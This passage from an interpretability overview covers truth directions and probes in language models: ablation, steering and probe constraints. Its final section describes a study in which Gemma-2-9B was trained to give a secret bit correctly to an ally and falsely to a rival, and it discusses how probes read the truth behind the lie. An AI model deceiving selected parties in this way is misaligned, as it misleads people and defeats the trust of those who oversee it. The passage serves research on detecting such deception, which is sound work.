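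They then subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features from the top of both rankings changed 13 per cent of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing equally large groups that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 per cent, and removing random groups changed about 1 per cent. The gap between the first two kinds of group narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

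After removing the 16 shared features, Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still always answered "True" or "False". This rules out gibberish, but a model that always said "False" would also pass the check. On 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The features clearly affect the answer, but this experiment can't show whether they carry information about the statement or just a preference for saying "True".

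Tests that ask for a "Yes" or "No" have the same ambiguity. In *From Directions to Cones* (2025), adding a truth direction should turn "No" into "Yes" for a false statement, and removing it should turn "Yes" into "No" for a true one. A direction that only promotes the word "Yes" would pass both tests. Asking the model to answer "No" when a statement is true would distinguish the two, because adding a truth direction should then make "No" more likely.

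In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measure the effect of an intervention on the model's representation of a second sentence, rather than on its answer word. They give the model a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". They then shift the premise's activation along a truth direction and measure whether the hypothesis moves along the same direction. Shifting the premise toward "true" should move the hypothesis toward "true" if the premise supports it, and toward "false" if the premise contradicts it. A model that merely copied the shift forward would move the hypothesis toward "true" in both cases. They tested directions found by CCS and by supervised methods, and their results suggest that the model uses such directions, among other things, to draw inferences.

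A model could plausibly use truth in this way because doing so helps it predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which improved its predictions of the next text.

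A direction that affects a model may still be of little use for correcting its mistakes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found both general truth directions and directions specific to one kind of falsehood, and intervened along them while Llama-8B answered 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions had much larger effects than a general one. But the effects were strongest when the model was already confident, and the interventions seemed to reinforce correct answers rather than fix wrong ones.

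An ordinary probe is trained only to predict correctly, so nothing in its training favours directions that affect the model's output. One response is to restrict the probe to those directions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) identifies them, then projects the probe's weights back onto them after every training step. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, while shifts along the probe's direction changed the generated text much more effectively, especially in early and middle layers.

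### Shifts outside the normal range

Shifting an activation too far can give misleading results, even along a good direction. In the example with four activations, subtracting (2, 0) from (5, 3) gives (3, 3), which occurs in the data, but subtracting three times as much gives (−1, 3), which is unlike any activation there. Later layers never learned to process such activations, so the model's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

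Researchers can measure how much else an intervention changes. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model, the activations lost 5.7 per cent of their length on average, and the next-token probabilities changed only slightly. It also helps to shift activations along the probe's direction by several different amounts, since an effect that appears only with very large shifts is weaker evidence that the model normally uses that direction.

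### Using the truth to give a false answer

A model can use the correct answer without reporting it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, and trained them to report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. One version of Gemma-2-9B gave the rival the wrong bit every time, which it could do only by using the correct bit to work out the wrong one.

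A probe trained on conversations with both the ally and the rival read the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, because the required answer always matches the true bit for an ally and is always its opposite for a rival. Neither score shows which activations the model used to produce its false answers. The prompt stated the bit, and Jayabahu notes that the probe may have read a copy of it that remained in the activations.
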